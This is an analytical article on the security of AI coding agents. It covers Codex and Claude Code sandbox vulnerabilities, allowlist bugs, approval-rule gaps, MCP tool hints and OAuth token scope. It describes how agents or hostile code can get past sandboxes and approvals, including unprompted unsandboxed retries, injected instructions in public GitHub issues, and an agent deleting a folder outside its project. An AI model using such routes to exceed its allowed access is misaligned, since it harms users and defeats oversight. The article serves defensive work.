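OpenAI's fix uses separate variables for the command's directory and the policy's directory. The model can still choose the command's directory, but Codex sets the policy's directory to the folder where the user started the session. Codex also canonicalizes this path, converting it to a standard form so that two spellings of the same location are not treated as different folders. The companion extension for code editors needed its own update, to version 0.4.12, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025).

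OpenAI could instead have refused every working directory outside the project, but that would have blocked harmless commands that only read files elsewhere. Separating the two directories lets those commands run, but users who want Codex to write in several folders must add the extra ones to their settings.

The boundary now depends on where the user starts Codex, and it can still be broader than expected. Starting Codex in the home folder in workspace-write mode makes most of the user's personal files writable. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, which would include most home folders. The workspace also includes temporary directories such as /tmp, and users can list all of its folders with /status.

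A confined program or model must not supply the values that define its own limits. SELinux had the same weakness when it checked requested permissions, because a process could set READ_IMPLIES_EXEC on itself. A confined party can still ask for wider limits if someone else decides. In Claude Code, for example, the model can ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox by adding a parameter. In manual mode, the user normally has to approve the retry, but in the mode that bypasses permission checks, it runs without a prompt, so the model effectively decides for itself. Users can prevent this by setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false, which makes Claude Code ignore the parameter.

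### Settings files inside the sandbox

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a folder named .claude inside the project, and sandboxed commands can normally write to the project. Unless the sandbox protects the settings files, a command can also edit them to change the rules for the next session.

Claude Code made settings.local.json read-only, but before version 2.1.2 it did not protect settings.json if that file was missing at start-up, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail*, published in February 2026. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file with a hook in it. The next time the user started Claude Code, the hook would run outside the sandbox with the user's own access.

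Unlike the Codex fault, this one occurred in a sandbox that had the right writable folder from the start. Its developers had protected the files that existed at start-up, but not a file that might be created later. To find this gap, a tester would have had to start without the file and try to create it, because checking the permissions of every existing file would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI's documentation describes a similar condition in Codex, whose sandbox makes each of the project's .codex and .agents folders read-only "when it exists as a directory." Codex may not have the same fault, but an administrator who relies on this protection should also test a project without those folders.

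Settings inside a project are risky even if no command changes them, because the project may have come from a stranger. Claude Code therefore ignores project settings that would turn off the sandbox's file restrictions. Anthropic later added similar protection for the setting that lets Claude Code retry commands outside the sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a downloaded project could turn these retries back on even if the user had turned them off in their personal settings.

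### An empty list that allowed every domain

The allowedDomains setting in sandbox-runtime lists the domains that commands may reach. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-66479*, the documentation stated that an empty list should block all network access. Before version 0.0.16, an empty list instead left the network unrestricted on both Linux and macOS.

When the list of allowed domains contained at least one entry, sandbox-runtime cut the command off from the network and started a proxy, a program that relayed connections only to the listed domains. An empty list required no proxy, so the code checked whether the number of domains was greater than zero before starting one. However, it mistakenly used the same check to decide whether to restrict the network at all. With an empty list, sandbox-runtime therefore started no proxy and applied no network restriction.

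| Network settings | Before 0.0.16 | From 0.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| Empty list of allowed domains | Unrestricted | No access |
| One allowed domain | That domain only | That domain only |

The fix uses separate variables for the two decisions. Sandbox-runtime now restricts the network whenever the user provides any network settings, and starts the proxy only if there are domains to allow. On Linux, it runs the command in an empty network namespace, a private copy of the network system with no outside connection, so the command can reach the internet only if sandbox-runtime gives it a route to the proxy.

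Before the repair, a user who deleted the last domain from the allowlist would have allowed all domains. Testing the sandbox with one domain on the list would not have revealed this, because the filter worked correctly in that case. An empty allowlist therefore needs a separate test from a missing list or a list with entries.

Programmers can easily confuse "none" with "not set," and the phrase "no allowed domains" could mean either. They often replace a missing list with an empty one so that later code can count the entries without first checking whether the list exists. The code then can't distinguish a user who wants no connections from one who never configured the setting.

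Some developers treat the two cases alike on purpose. htekdev's *Network Sandboxing*, the documentation for a small agent project, explains that scripts can reach any host if the list is missing or empty. The project kept this rule so that an upgrade would not break setups written before the sandbox existed. Other products use different conventions:

- In Blaxel's *Proxy domains*, which documents a hosted sandbox service, an empty allowedDomains list permits every domain that the user has not explicitly forbidden.
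- E2B, another sandbox provider, distinguishes the two cases for DNS servers, which translate domain names into network addresses. If a user who filters by domain leaves the list out, E2B allows Google's public server, while an empty list allows none.
- In Codex, once the user has turned on network access and its domain filter, a missing list allows no external destinations.

A user who copies an empty allowedDomains list from Claude Code's settings to Blaxel's would therefore change the sandbox's network access from none to almost unlimited. Developers could avoid the ambiguity by requiring an explicit value, such as "all", for unrestricted access. But settings files that rely on omitting the list would then stop working as before, which htekdev wanted to avoid.

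A sandbox can also fail when the list has entries. In April 2026, HKUDS (2026), a group that publishes agent software, merged a fix for the part of its sandbox that uses Docker. The code had opened the whole network whenever the list contained a domain, because it had no filter for individual domains. An empty list didn't trigger the fault, so testing only that case would have missed it.

Anthropic's fix reached Claude Code on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. The sandbox had been generally available since 20 October. Security researcher Aonan Guan complained that Anthropic had published the vulnerability under the library's name and had not warned Claude Code's users. His criticism seems fair, because users were unlikely to notice the flaw themselves.

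### Comparing the severity scores

Under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10, the Codex fault scored 8.6. The sandbox-runtime fault scored only 1.8, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025). The ratings behind the two scores differ in almost every respect:

| | Codex CLI | sandbox-runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Network | Local |
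| Special conditions required | No | Yes |
| Privileges required | Low | High |
| User involvement | Passive | None |
| Effect on confidentiality | High | Low |
| Effect on integrity | High | None |
| Effect on availability | High | None |

Some of this gap reflects a real difference in harm. The Codex fault let commands alter files across the user's account, whereas the sandbox-runtime fault gave them only network access and affected only users who had allowed no domains. That restriction may be the special condition in the table.

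The other ratings for sandbox-runtime are harder to accept. A sandbox is meant to contain code that is already running and may be hostile, so it seems wrong to assume that an attacker would first need high privileges. The low rating for confidentiality also depends on what the command can read. Claude Code's current documentation describes blocking access to the home folder as optional. If the folder isn't blocked, a command with an open network connection could send out passwords or keys stored there.

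Other scores for the same fault vary widely with their assumptions. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) gives it 2.3 under CVSS 3.1, while Tenable also lists a score of 10 under version 3.0. The 10 is no more convincing than the 1.8, because it is based on high effects on integrity and availability but none on confidentiality, which should be the main concern for a fault that opens a network connection. The scores for the Codex fault are closer together, at 8.6 under version 4.0 and 8.0 under version 3.1.

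These are base scores, which describe a flaw in general and don't measure its effect on a particular organisation or the likelihood of an attack. CVSS has optional ratings for local circumstances, but CVELogic's *CVE-2025-59532* shows some of them still undefined for the Codex fault. A separate system, EPSS, estimates how likely an attack is. Tenable lists the EPSS estimate for the sandbox-runtime fault as 0.00017, or about 1 in 5,900.

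Neither system measures how far the effective permissions differed from the user's settings. A team that used an empty list to keep credentials from leaving a machine lost all of its network protection, but a team that had allowed a single domain was still protected. An administrator can learn more by checking which setting was in use than from the score of 1.8.

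## Approval rules that match names and descriptions

A sandbox limits the commands an agent runs, but many of the agent's actions happen outside it. For those, the user depends on approval rules, which match a tool's name, the text of a command, or a description written by the tool's developer. An approved action runs with the authority of the process that carries it out, which may be able to do far more than the name suggests. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the command checkers of eight coding agents and found that all eight allowed some actions whose effects the policy forbade.

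### How a rule matches a call

A rule in Claude Code consists of a tool's name and often a pattern, such as a file path or the beginning of a command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies the rules in a fixed order:

1. If a deny rule matches the call, Claude Code refuses it.
2. Otherwise, if an ask rule matches, Claude Code asks the user.
3. Otherwise, if an allow rule matches, Claude Code runs the call.

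If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. A specific rule does not override a general one, so a user who denies every command beginning with "aws" can't separately allow a harmless one. Written instructions to the model may change which calls it makes but not which calls Claude Code allows.

For shell commands, Claude Code compares the rule with the command's text. It checks each command in a chained line separately and ignores some prefixes, such as one that sets a time limit. But it can't recognise every way of starting a program. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of the command the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program."

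Codex also has command rules, and OpenAI explains that a rule's pattern must be an exact prefix of the command. In one of its examples, a rule fails to match because an option comes between the expected words. When an allow rule fails to match, the result is usually just an unnecessary prompt, but when a deny rule fails to match, the command may run.

### What file rules and the sandbox cover

Suppose a user of Claude Code adds a rule against reading a file of passwords. Whether the rule works depends on how the agent reaches the file:

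| How the agent reaches the file | File rule alone | Sandbox that blocks the file |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file tool | Applies | Does not apply |
| Recognised shell command that names the file | Applies | Applies |
| Script that opens the file itself | Does not apply | Applies |
| Local MCP server or hook | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Before a tool runs, Claude Code checks the path in the call against its file rules. If the agent starts a Python script, the call contains the script's name but not the names of the files it will open. When the script then tries to open the password file, the operating system allows it because the script runs under the user's account. The sandbox can block this because its limits also apply to programs that a command starts.

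Other products have the same gap. WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules* warns that a program started from the shell can still change a file when a rule forbids editing it. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code tells users that a control on one way of accessing a file does not automatically cover the other.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code adds the paths in permission rules to the sandbox's configuration, so when the sandbox is on, a rule against reading a file also stops scripts from reading it. Writing a permission rule and turning on the sandbox, which is off by default, is therefore safer than blocking the file only in the sandbox settings. To cover MCP servers and hooks too, the user can run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

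The connection between the two layers can also widen permissions. If a user allows the agent's web tool to fetch pages from a domain, Claude Code adds that domain to the list that sandboxed commands can reach. The user agreed to let the agent read a website, but any command in the sandbox can now send data there. An allow rule for a command also approves a retry of that command outside the sandbox. Someone who wrote the rule because the sandbox would contain the command may have given the command all the access their account has. An ask rule for unsandboxed retries overrides the allow rule and restores the prompt.

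### Letting the compiler read what the agent may not

Blocking a file for every process doesn't work if one of them needs to read it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes using a coding agent on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's source files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler must read these files to build the program. The agent runs the compiler and uses its error messages to correct the code, but it must not read these files itself, because anything it reads leaves the machine.

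Roy listed 15 ways the protected text could reach the agent. The sandbox alone covered seven of them, the permission rules alone covered one, both covered two, and neither covered the other five. The container the agent ran in covered none, because the build needed the files inside it.

The five uncovered routes went through build recipes, version-control history, hooks, an MCP server and the compiler. In each, a program that the rules already permit reads the file on the agent's behalf. The compiler is the hardest case because it can output source text as well as compile it. A rule can name the compiler or the file, but it can't specify why the compiler opens the file.

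These counts are weak evidence about how other installations would behave. Roy was the only rater and tried only two of the 15 routes, both of which Claude Code refused. Of the table's 60 entries, which cover four mechanisms for each route, Roy took four from the rules themselves and five from the vendor's documentation. Roy reasoned out another 21, and the remaining 30 followed from how the system was set up. Some entries may be out of date, since Claude Code now checks file rules when a command redirects its input from a file. The point about purpose does not depend on the counts, and it applies to any agent whose rules name only commands and paths.

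Roy also tracked a list of forbidden commands over five weeks, during which it grew from 14 rules to 586. Successive revisions added 118, 13, 4 and finally no new command names. The list was still incomplete when revisions stopped adding names, because the rules for 15 commands already on it protected a folder but not a separate file that needed the same protection. The last revision fixed this omission.

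The rules also got in the way of ordinary work. Claude Code refused 64 commands in seven weeks. Of these, 54 were lines that chained several commands together, and Claude Code refused the whole line even though only one command in it had broken a rule.

An administrator could do better with SELinux by labeling the protected files so that the compiler's domain can read them and the agent's can't. But an ordinary user in a container can't load such a policy, and the compiler could still include protected text in its output. Roy also considers keeping the files under a second account that runs builds on request and filters the results. If that account reports only success or failure, the agent can't see what to correct, but if it returns the error message, it may reveal a protected line. Roy kept the existing arrangement and accepts that build output may leak protected text. Anyone whose build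 doesn't need the protected files can avoid the problem by leaving them out of the container.

### Tools that declare themselves harmless

An allow rule in Claude Code can name an MCP tool and its server but not the tool's arguments. A name may reveal little about what the tool does, so MCP lets servers describe their tools' risks. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026), the March 2025 revision of the protocol defined four yes-or-no hints for this purpose. One indicates whether a tool only reads data, and another whether it may do something destructive.

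In July 2026, Codex's developers added an approval mode based on the read-only hint. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that in this mode, Codex runs a tool without asking if the tool declares itself read-only, and asks before running any other tool. Someone who connects Codex to a database can now review every change without having to approve every search.

But the hint is only a claim by the server. Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* that Codex does not check it, so a malicious or faulty server could declare that a tool that deletes records is read-only. Codex would then run the tool without an approval prompt, and the server would delete the records if its account had permission to. This resembles the earlier sandbox fault in which the model could choose its own writable folder, because here the server supplies the value that determines whether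 anyone reviews its actions.

In the new mode, Codex asks for approval before using a tool that has no read-only hint. According to OpenAI, it also always asks about a tool that "advertises a destructive annotation", even if it is also marked read-only. These precautions protect users when hints are missing or contradictory, but not when they are false. It makes sense to believe a hint that leads to more checking, since a dishonest operator gains little by labeling a server's tools dangerous, but a hint that leads to less checking needs other support, such as a database account that can't make changes.

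Vaughan recommends using only approved servers, adding automated review and relying on the sandbox as the firm boundary. But a sandbox on the user's computer can't restrict a server running on another machine. For remote servers, the user has to rely on choosing them carefully and limiting the accounts they use.

### Sorting tools by consequence

A tool with an accurate read-only hint may still expose the private messages it reads. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried sorting tools by their consequences, such as spending money, deleting something or reading private data. A user could then write one rule for each consequence instead of one for each tool.

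Yan built a proxy that sits between the agent and an MCP server. A language model in the proxy reads each tool's name, description and list of arguments and assigns it one or more labels. Three people labelled 120 tools, which Yan chose to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The model assigned exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69% of the 100 tools, and matched the main action for 90%.

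Yan then simulated rules that should never allow a given type of action. The proxy failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user about tools the model was unsure of reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. This helped only a little because the model was often confident when it was wrong. The model reported low confidence for only three of the 120 tools. When Yan had it classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs.

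The model also labels a tool as a whole, regardless of the arguments in each call, so a tool that can either read or delete records gets the same labels for both uses.

Like the model, the three people had read only the tools' names, descriptions and argument lists. They had not run the tools or inspected their code, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the labels matched what the tools do. A misleading description could have fooled both the people and the model, and no central authority verifies the descriptions that MCP servers provide. Yan did not test deliberately misleading descriptions and concludes that the proxy is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

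### Rules that users write in advance

Yan also tested whether such rules protect people when every label is correct. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, going beyond those tasks. One group approved or denied each action. In another, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information.

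| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

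Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later, and they often said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. For private information, "never" would have blocked two instances of overreach without interfering with any necessary action, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Their choice was understandable, since they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule.

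Approving overreach was not always a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and all 31 participants in the rules group who were asked about it approved it. They may well have wanted the call. Without that action, approval was still about 61% in the rules group and 32% among people who were asked to approve each action, so the difference does not depend on it.

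The study was also limited because no real money or data was at stake and the four categories were broad. Yan assigned the last recruits only to the rules group, although the result was similar among earlier recruits. The study can't show why people in the rules group approved more, partly because they saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask".

One argument for Android's permission groups was that people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. These results give it little support. The two groups of people who saw fewer prompts did not refuse more of the overreach they were asked about. People who wrote rules also did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

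Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to someone the user has repeatedly approved while still requiring approval for new recipients. Such rules would let the user make more decisions in advance, but they would have to match a call's arguments as well as the tool's name. A server can add new arguments after the user has written the rule.

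## Tool calls that run with the server's credentials

A permission rule that matches every argument of a tool call still does not check which account the call will use. When an agent uses an outside service such as GitHub, the MCP server usually holds the credential. That credential limits what the call can reach, so a user who approves reading one issue may have approved reading issues in every project the credential covers.

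### Whose authority a call uses

On GitHub, a repository holds a project's code, along with the "issues" in which people report bugs or ask for changes. Reading an issue through an MCP server takes four steps:

1. The agent sends the server the tool's name and its arguments, such as the repository and the issue number.
2. The server loads an access token, a string that GitHub accepts in place of a password.
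3. The server sends its own request to GitHub with the token attached.
4. GitHub checks what the token allows and returns the issue, which the server passes to the agent.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside systems authorize requests made with the server's credentials by the server's identity alone. GitHub, for example, can't identify who made the original call. In the formula e = T(r, s), the server's token is part of s, and an approval prompt may not show it.

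*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name. It describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the company's compiler permission to write to any file in a system directory so that it could record statistics in a file there. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

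The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Nobody had bypassed a check. Hardy notes that the code for debugging output was correct when its developers wrote it, and became unsafe only when the compiler received the licence.

An MCP server can make the same mistake as the compiler, because the agent chooses the object and the server's token supplies the authority. The compiler could have used the user's own authority to write the debugging file, but many MCP servers have only their stored token.

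### Requested and issued scopes

Many services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application, or client, asks the service's authorization server for a token and lists the scopes (named sets of permissions) it wants.

Under section 3.3 of *OAuth 2.0* (RFC 6749; Hardt, 2012), the authorization server may ignore some or all of the scopes a client requests, based on its own policy or the user's instructions. If the client names no scope, the server must either use a default or refuse the request. If the issued scopes differ from the requested ones, the server must report the issued scopes to the client. This requirement covers only the message to the client, so a user or agent learns of the difference only if the client passes it on.

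Even an accurate list of scopes can mislead someone who doesn't know what each one includes. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the scope "user" includes "user:email", which lets an app read the user's email addresses. If an app requests both, GitHub records only "user". A monitor that searched the token's list for "user:email" would wrongly report that the app could not read the addresses.

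The much broader "repo" scope covers reading and writing code in public and private repositories, and managing an organization's projects, team memberships and other resources. OAuth apps can't limit their source code access to read-only, so an app that only needs to read private code must also receive permission to change it.

A request that names no scope can also produce a broad token. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* describes a user who has approved the "user" scope for one token and the "repo" scope for another. If the app then requests a token without naming a scope, GitHub issues one with both scopes and doesn't show the user the list of scopes again. As with Android's permission groups, an earlier approval determines the result of a later request.

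GitHub lists a token's scopes in a response header, so the server's operator can check them, but the header does not list the repositories those scopes cover. Similarly, according to *Resource Token Response Parameter*, a draft standard by McGuinness (2026), an OAuth client can request a token that works only with a particular resource but has no standard way to confirm that the authorization server applied the limit.

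### One public issue and 600 readable ones

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent review a public issue and may thereby give the agent access to every repository exposed through the tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the server's token reaches 12 repositories, four public and eight private, with 50 issues each. The user wants the agent to read one public issue.

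What the agent can read without another prompt is the overlap between the user's approval and the token's reach:

effective = approved ∩ reachable with the token

| What the user approves | Issues approved | Effective, token for all 12 repositories | Effective, token for the public repository only |
|---|---|---|---|
| This call only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any issue in this repository | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Every call to this tool | No limit | 600 | 50 |

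With a standing approval for the tool and the broad token, the agent can read 599 issues the user did not intend it to read, 400 of them private. With the narrower token, it can read only 49 such issues, all of them public. On GitHub, a token with no scopes gives read-only access to public information, which should be enough for this task.

The effective set can also grow after the approval. If the user joins a thirteenth project with 50 issues, a token with the "repo" scope reaches those too, which raises the total from 600 to 650 issues without a prompt.

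The excess permissions matter because anyone can post a public issue that contains instructions to fetch private data. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security company Invariant Labs about reaching private repositories through GitHub's MCP server.

### Approving a boundary instead of a tool

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers and asks for approval when a call goes beyond what the user has already allowed. It describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from (i), where it goes (o), whether it is sensitive (t), and which effects the call has (E), such as reading or deleting. An earlier approval with the properties i′, o′, t′ and E′ covers a new call only if

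i ⊑ i′, o ⊑ o′, t ⊑ t′ and E ⊆ E′

where ⊑ means "falls within". Approval to read a sales folder therefore covers another file in that folder, but not the user's whole home directory, and not deleting anything. When a call falls outside every approval, the user can choose how widely the new one should apply. Users can also write prohibitions that no later approval overrides.

Two public GitHub repositories might look identical under these four properties, since both are on the public internet. The issue example would therefore need a pattern that matches the particular resource, which ConLeash can add.

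The researchers tested ConLeash in three ways:

| Test | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 984 sequences of calls (3,538 steps) for 13 MCP servers | 98.2% of decisions correct |
| Recorded work | 50 sessions by six developers (1,435 calls) | Detected 278 of 291 boundary crossings |
| User study | 16 people | "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% under tool-level approval |

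The benchmark is the weakest evidence. A language model generated the sequences, and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. The score therefore mostly measures how consistently ConLeash's model classifies calls, and is little evidence of whether ConLeash's boundaries match what users want.

The recorded sessions are more realistic, although the researchers labelled the crossings by their own definition. A standing approval for a tool caught none of the 291 crossings, as expected from its design. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges each call's risk, caught six. It let an agent that had been working in one project delete a folder in another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode is meant to stop inherently dangerous actions and doesn't track what the user approved earlier.

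In the user study, people chose lasting approvals more often with ConLeash, but each approval had a limited scope. These approvals let 41.9% of calls through without a prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred the system. Before the study, 13 had said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Android's permission groups were meant to reduce the same prompt fatigue. Prompting at the boundary still relies on the user to refuse overreach, and people in Yan's study often approved it when asked.

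ConLeash also slows the agent down. Its policy check takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the model takes 4.69 seconds to classify each call, which adds nearly eight minutes to a task with 100 calls. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing classifications in advance would remove most of the delay.

### One caller's authorization used for another

ConLeash checks only the calls that pass through it. If another program can reach the same MCP server, the server may run that program's calls with the token it obtained for the first user. Huang and colleagues call this "caller identity confusion". In the issue example, a stranger's agent could read all 600 issues without a GitHub account.

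To measure how common the problem is, Huang and colleagues collected the code of 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their tool, MCPAuthChecker, finds where each server receives a tool call and follows the code to sensitive operations, such as running a command or contacting a service. It looks for an authorization check along the way. When a check's effect was unclear from the code, the researchers ran the server to see whether a call succeeded.

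They classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Adding up the categories in their results gives these totals, with some servers counted more than once:

| Fault | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One authorization, stored and reused | 242 |
| Checks during operation that are partial or rely on shared memory | 1,639 |

The headline figure therefore covers more than the reuse of one caller's authorization, since many of these servers never check any caller. It may also understate the share of insecure servers, because the results list only 2,554 servers as secure and leave 737 in neither group. Of the servers classified as secure or insecure, about 53% are insecure. In a manual check of 100 projects, the tool missed 8% to 10% of the authorization cases it should have found and had a false positive rate of 4% to 5%.

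These figures describe code, but the danger depends on how people run it. A server without a caller check poses little risk if it runs on one person's computer and no untrusted program can reach it. The risk is much greater on a shared machine or an open network. The researchers found servers for the messaging service Slack and for Amazon's cloud costs that log in once with powerful credentials and then accept calls from anyone who can connect. The outside service receives the same valid credential whoever makes the call, so its records would not identify the actual caller.

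### Narrower tokens, caller checks and checks at the resource

The simplest remedy is to give the server a narrower token. GitHub recommends that developers consider its newer GitHub Apps, which have finer permissions than OAuth scopes. The code-search company Sourcegraph notes that user tokens for these apps reach only the repositories the app has explicit access to. This limit applies regardless of what the user has approved or who calls the server, and it adds no prompts during ordinary work. However, someone must choose the repositories at setup and add another whenever a task needs it. A developer with an existing OAuth app must also rebuild the connection.

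A server can also narrow its token for each call. *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, a message to the OAuth working group, quotes the part of the OAuth standard that lets a client use a long-lived refresh token to obtain access tokens with fewer scopes. If the service offers read-only tokens, a server could request one before running a tool that only reads. Users would see no extra prompts, but the developer would have to work out which scopes each tool needs, and each new token requires another request to the authorization server. This protects against a tool being tricked into misusing the server's access, but not against an attacker who takes over the server, because that attacker gets the refresh token and can request every scope it allows.

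Neither kind of narrowing stops a stranger from using whatever access remains. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues recommend that the server create a separate session for each connection, tie the token to that caller, and refuse tool calls from anyone without a session. Each new caller must then log in, which may interrupt agents that run unattended. In their sample code, the server compares a stored identity with a name passed in when the connection starts. A real server would also need to verify that name, because otherwise a caller could claim to be someone else.

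The outside service must still check whether the token's owner may access the particular object. In an example from the login company Auth0, a token with permission to read mail lets an app read its user's inbox but not another person's. Many services already make this check without a prompt. However, it can't distinguish the intended issue from the other 599, because the token's owner is allowed to read them all.

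Hardy's solution was the capability, a single item that both names an object and grants permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would have had a separate one for its statistics. Tymshare instead let programs state which of two authorities they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two. In the GitHub example, a capability would be a token for one issue, created when the user selects it. Selecting the issue could replace an approval prompt, but the service would have to create and track far more tokens.

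Hardy reports that capability-based systems were usually smaller than the alternatives and performed very well, though he worked for a company that made one. He also warns that adding capabilities to a traditional system, as most existing services would have to do, sometimes combined the disadvantages of both.

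## Tool updates that add arguments after approval

A narrow token limits what an MCP server can reach, but the server's developer can still change what an approved tool lets an agent do. Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer, has a tool named execute_command. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected calls with any other arguments. Version 0.1.35 added an argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. Calls that worked before the update still worked, but users who had approved the earlier version had not agreed to let the agent choose the shell.

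*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) uses this update to show how an approval can come to cover more than it did when the user gave it. If a user wrote a rule about commands with one shell in mind, the rule may no longer control what runs once the agent can pick another. The new argument accepted any string, not just the names of known shells. Many users may not have noticed the update. Copies of Desktop Commander installed with npx, a tool that downloads and runs packages, update automatically, according to the notes for a slightly later release (*github wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.37*).

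### Compatibility and non-amplification

An MCP tool's input schema lists its arguments and the values each may take. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the set of tools to change over time, and a server can notify the agent's software, or client, when it does. The notification doesn't include the changes, so the client has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one to find them.

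Developers usually check an update for backward compatibility, which means that the tool still accepts every call it accepted before. If [S] is the set of calls the old schema accepts and [S′] is the set the new one accepts, the update is compatible when

[S] ⊆ [S′]

This protects programs that use the tool, but it places no limit on what the new version may add. Ameur and colleagues therefore define a separate property, non-amplification. An update has this property if it allows no new effective value, or combination of values, for the arguments that carry authority:

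π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

Here K is the set of arguments that carry authority, and π_K[S] is the set of effective values they can take in calls that S accepts. An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how an action runs. Examples include a shell, a destination address and a target project, but not a limit on the number of search results.

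The two conditions run in opposite directions, so an update can satisfy either one without the other:

| | Old calls still work | Some old calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| No added authority | Only the description changes | An optional argument becomes required |
| Added authority | execute_command accepts a shell | The tool requires a new destination address |

### Why omitted arguments matter

The effective value of an argument is the value in the call or, if the call omits it, the default declared in the schema. If the schema declares no default, the server determines the value, which Ameur and colleagues write as ⊥. They distinguish ⊥ from an empty string or null, which a caller can send.

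Suppose a tool deletes old files from a folder. It has a required argument, folder, and an optional true-or-false argument, dry_run, which makes the tool list the files without deleting them. The tool refuses arguments that its schema doesn't list. An agent sends the same call under three versions of the schema, giving only the folder:

| Schema | Is the call accepted? | Effective value of dry_run |
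|---|---|---|
| dry_run defaults to true | Yes | true |
| dry_run defaults to false | Yes | false |
| dry_run removed | Yes | ⊥ (the server decides) |

With the original schema, the call only lists files. Changing the default for dry_run to false makes the same call delete them. Removing dry_run makes the result depend on the server, and a policy that refuses calls with dry_run set to false would not block the call.

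Comparing accepted calls would not reveal either change as a widening. The schema with the new default accepts exactly the same calls as the original, and the schema without dry_run accepts fewer. Removing the argument violates non-amplification because ⊥ was not a possible effective value before. Changing the default is less clearly a widening, since a caller could already set dry_run to false. Ameur and colleagues still count it as one, which makes sense for a user who approved the tool based on what it did by default.

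In the formula e = T(r, s), r is the call and s includes the server's defaults, some of which don't appear in the schema. For example, a user can set a default shell in Desktop Commander's configuration, according to the notes for the release that added the shell argument (*github wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*). Changing that setting can change how a command runs even if the call and the schema stay the same.

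### Deciding when to ask again

Ameur and colleagues turned non-amplification into a rule that a client can apply whenever a server publishes a new definition of an approved tool. The client works through these steps, and suspends the tool as soon as one of them finds a problem:

1. Suspend the tool if the server's identity has changed.
2. Suspend it if the client's own records now label an argument as harmless that they previously treated as carrying authority.
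3. Suspend it if the server no longer marks the tool as read-only, or now marks it as destructive or able to reach outside systems.
4. If the input schema is unchanged, keep the approval and stop, even if the description is different.
5. Suspend the tool if the old schema contains conditions that link several arguments, or if the client can't find a definition that the schema refers to.
6. Check each argument not labelled as harmless. Suspend the tool if the argument is new, has become optional, now accepts null or has a different default. Also suspend it if an argument has disappeared that was required or had a default, or if the tool has started to accept arguments its schema doesn't list.
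7. Suspend the tool unless the client can establish that each argument's new set of values falls within the old one.
8. Otherwise, keep the approval and use the new schema for the next comparison.

The client hides a suspended tool from the model and refuses calls to it. The user can approve the new version, restrict its use or reject it. If a later release removes the added authority, the old approval applies again.

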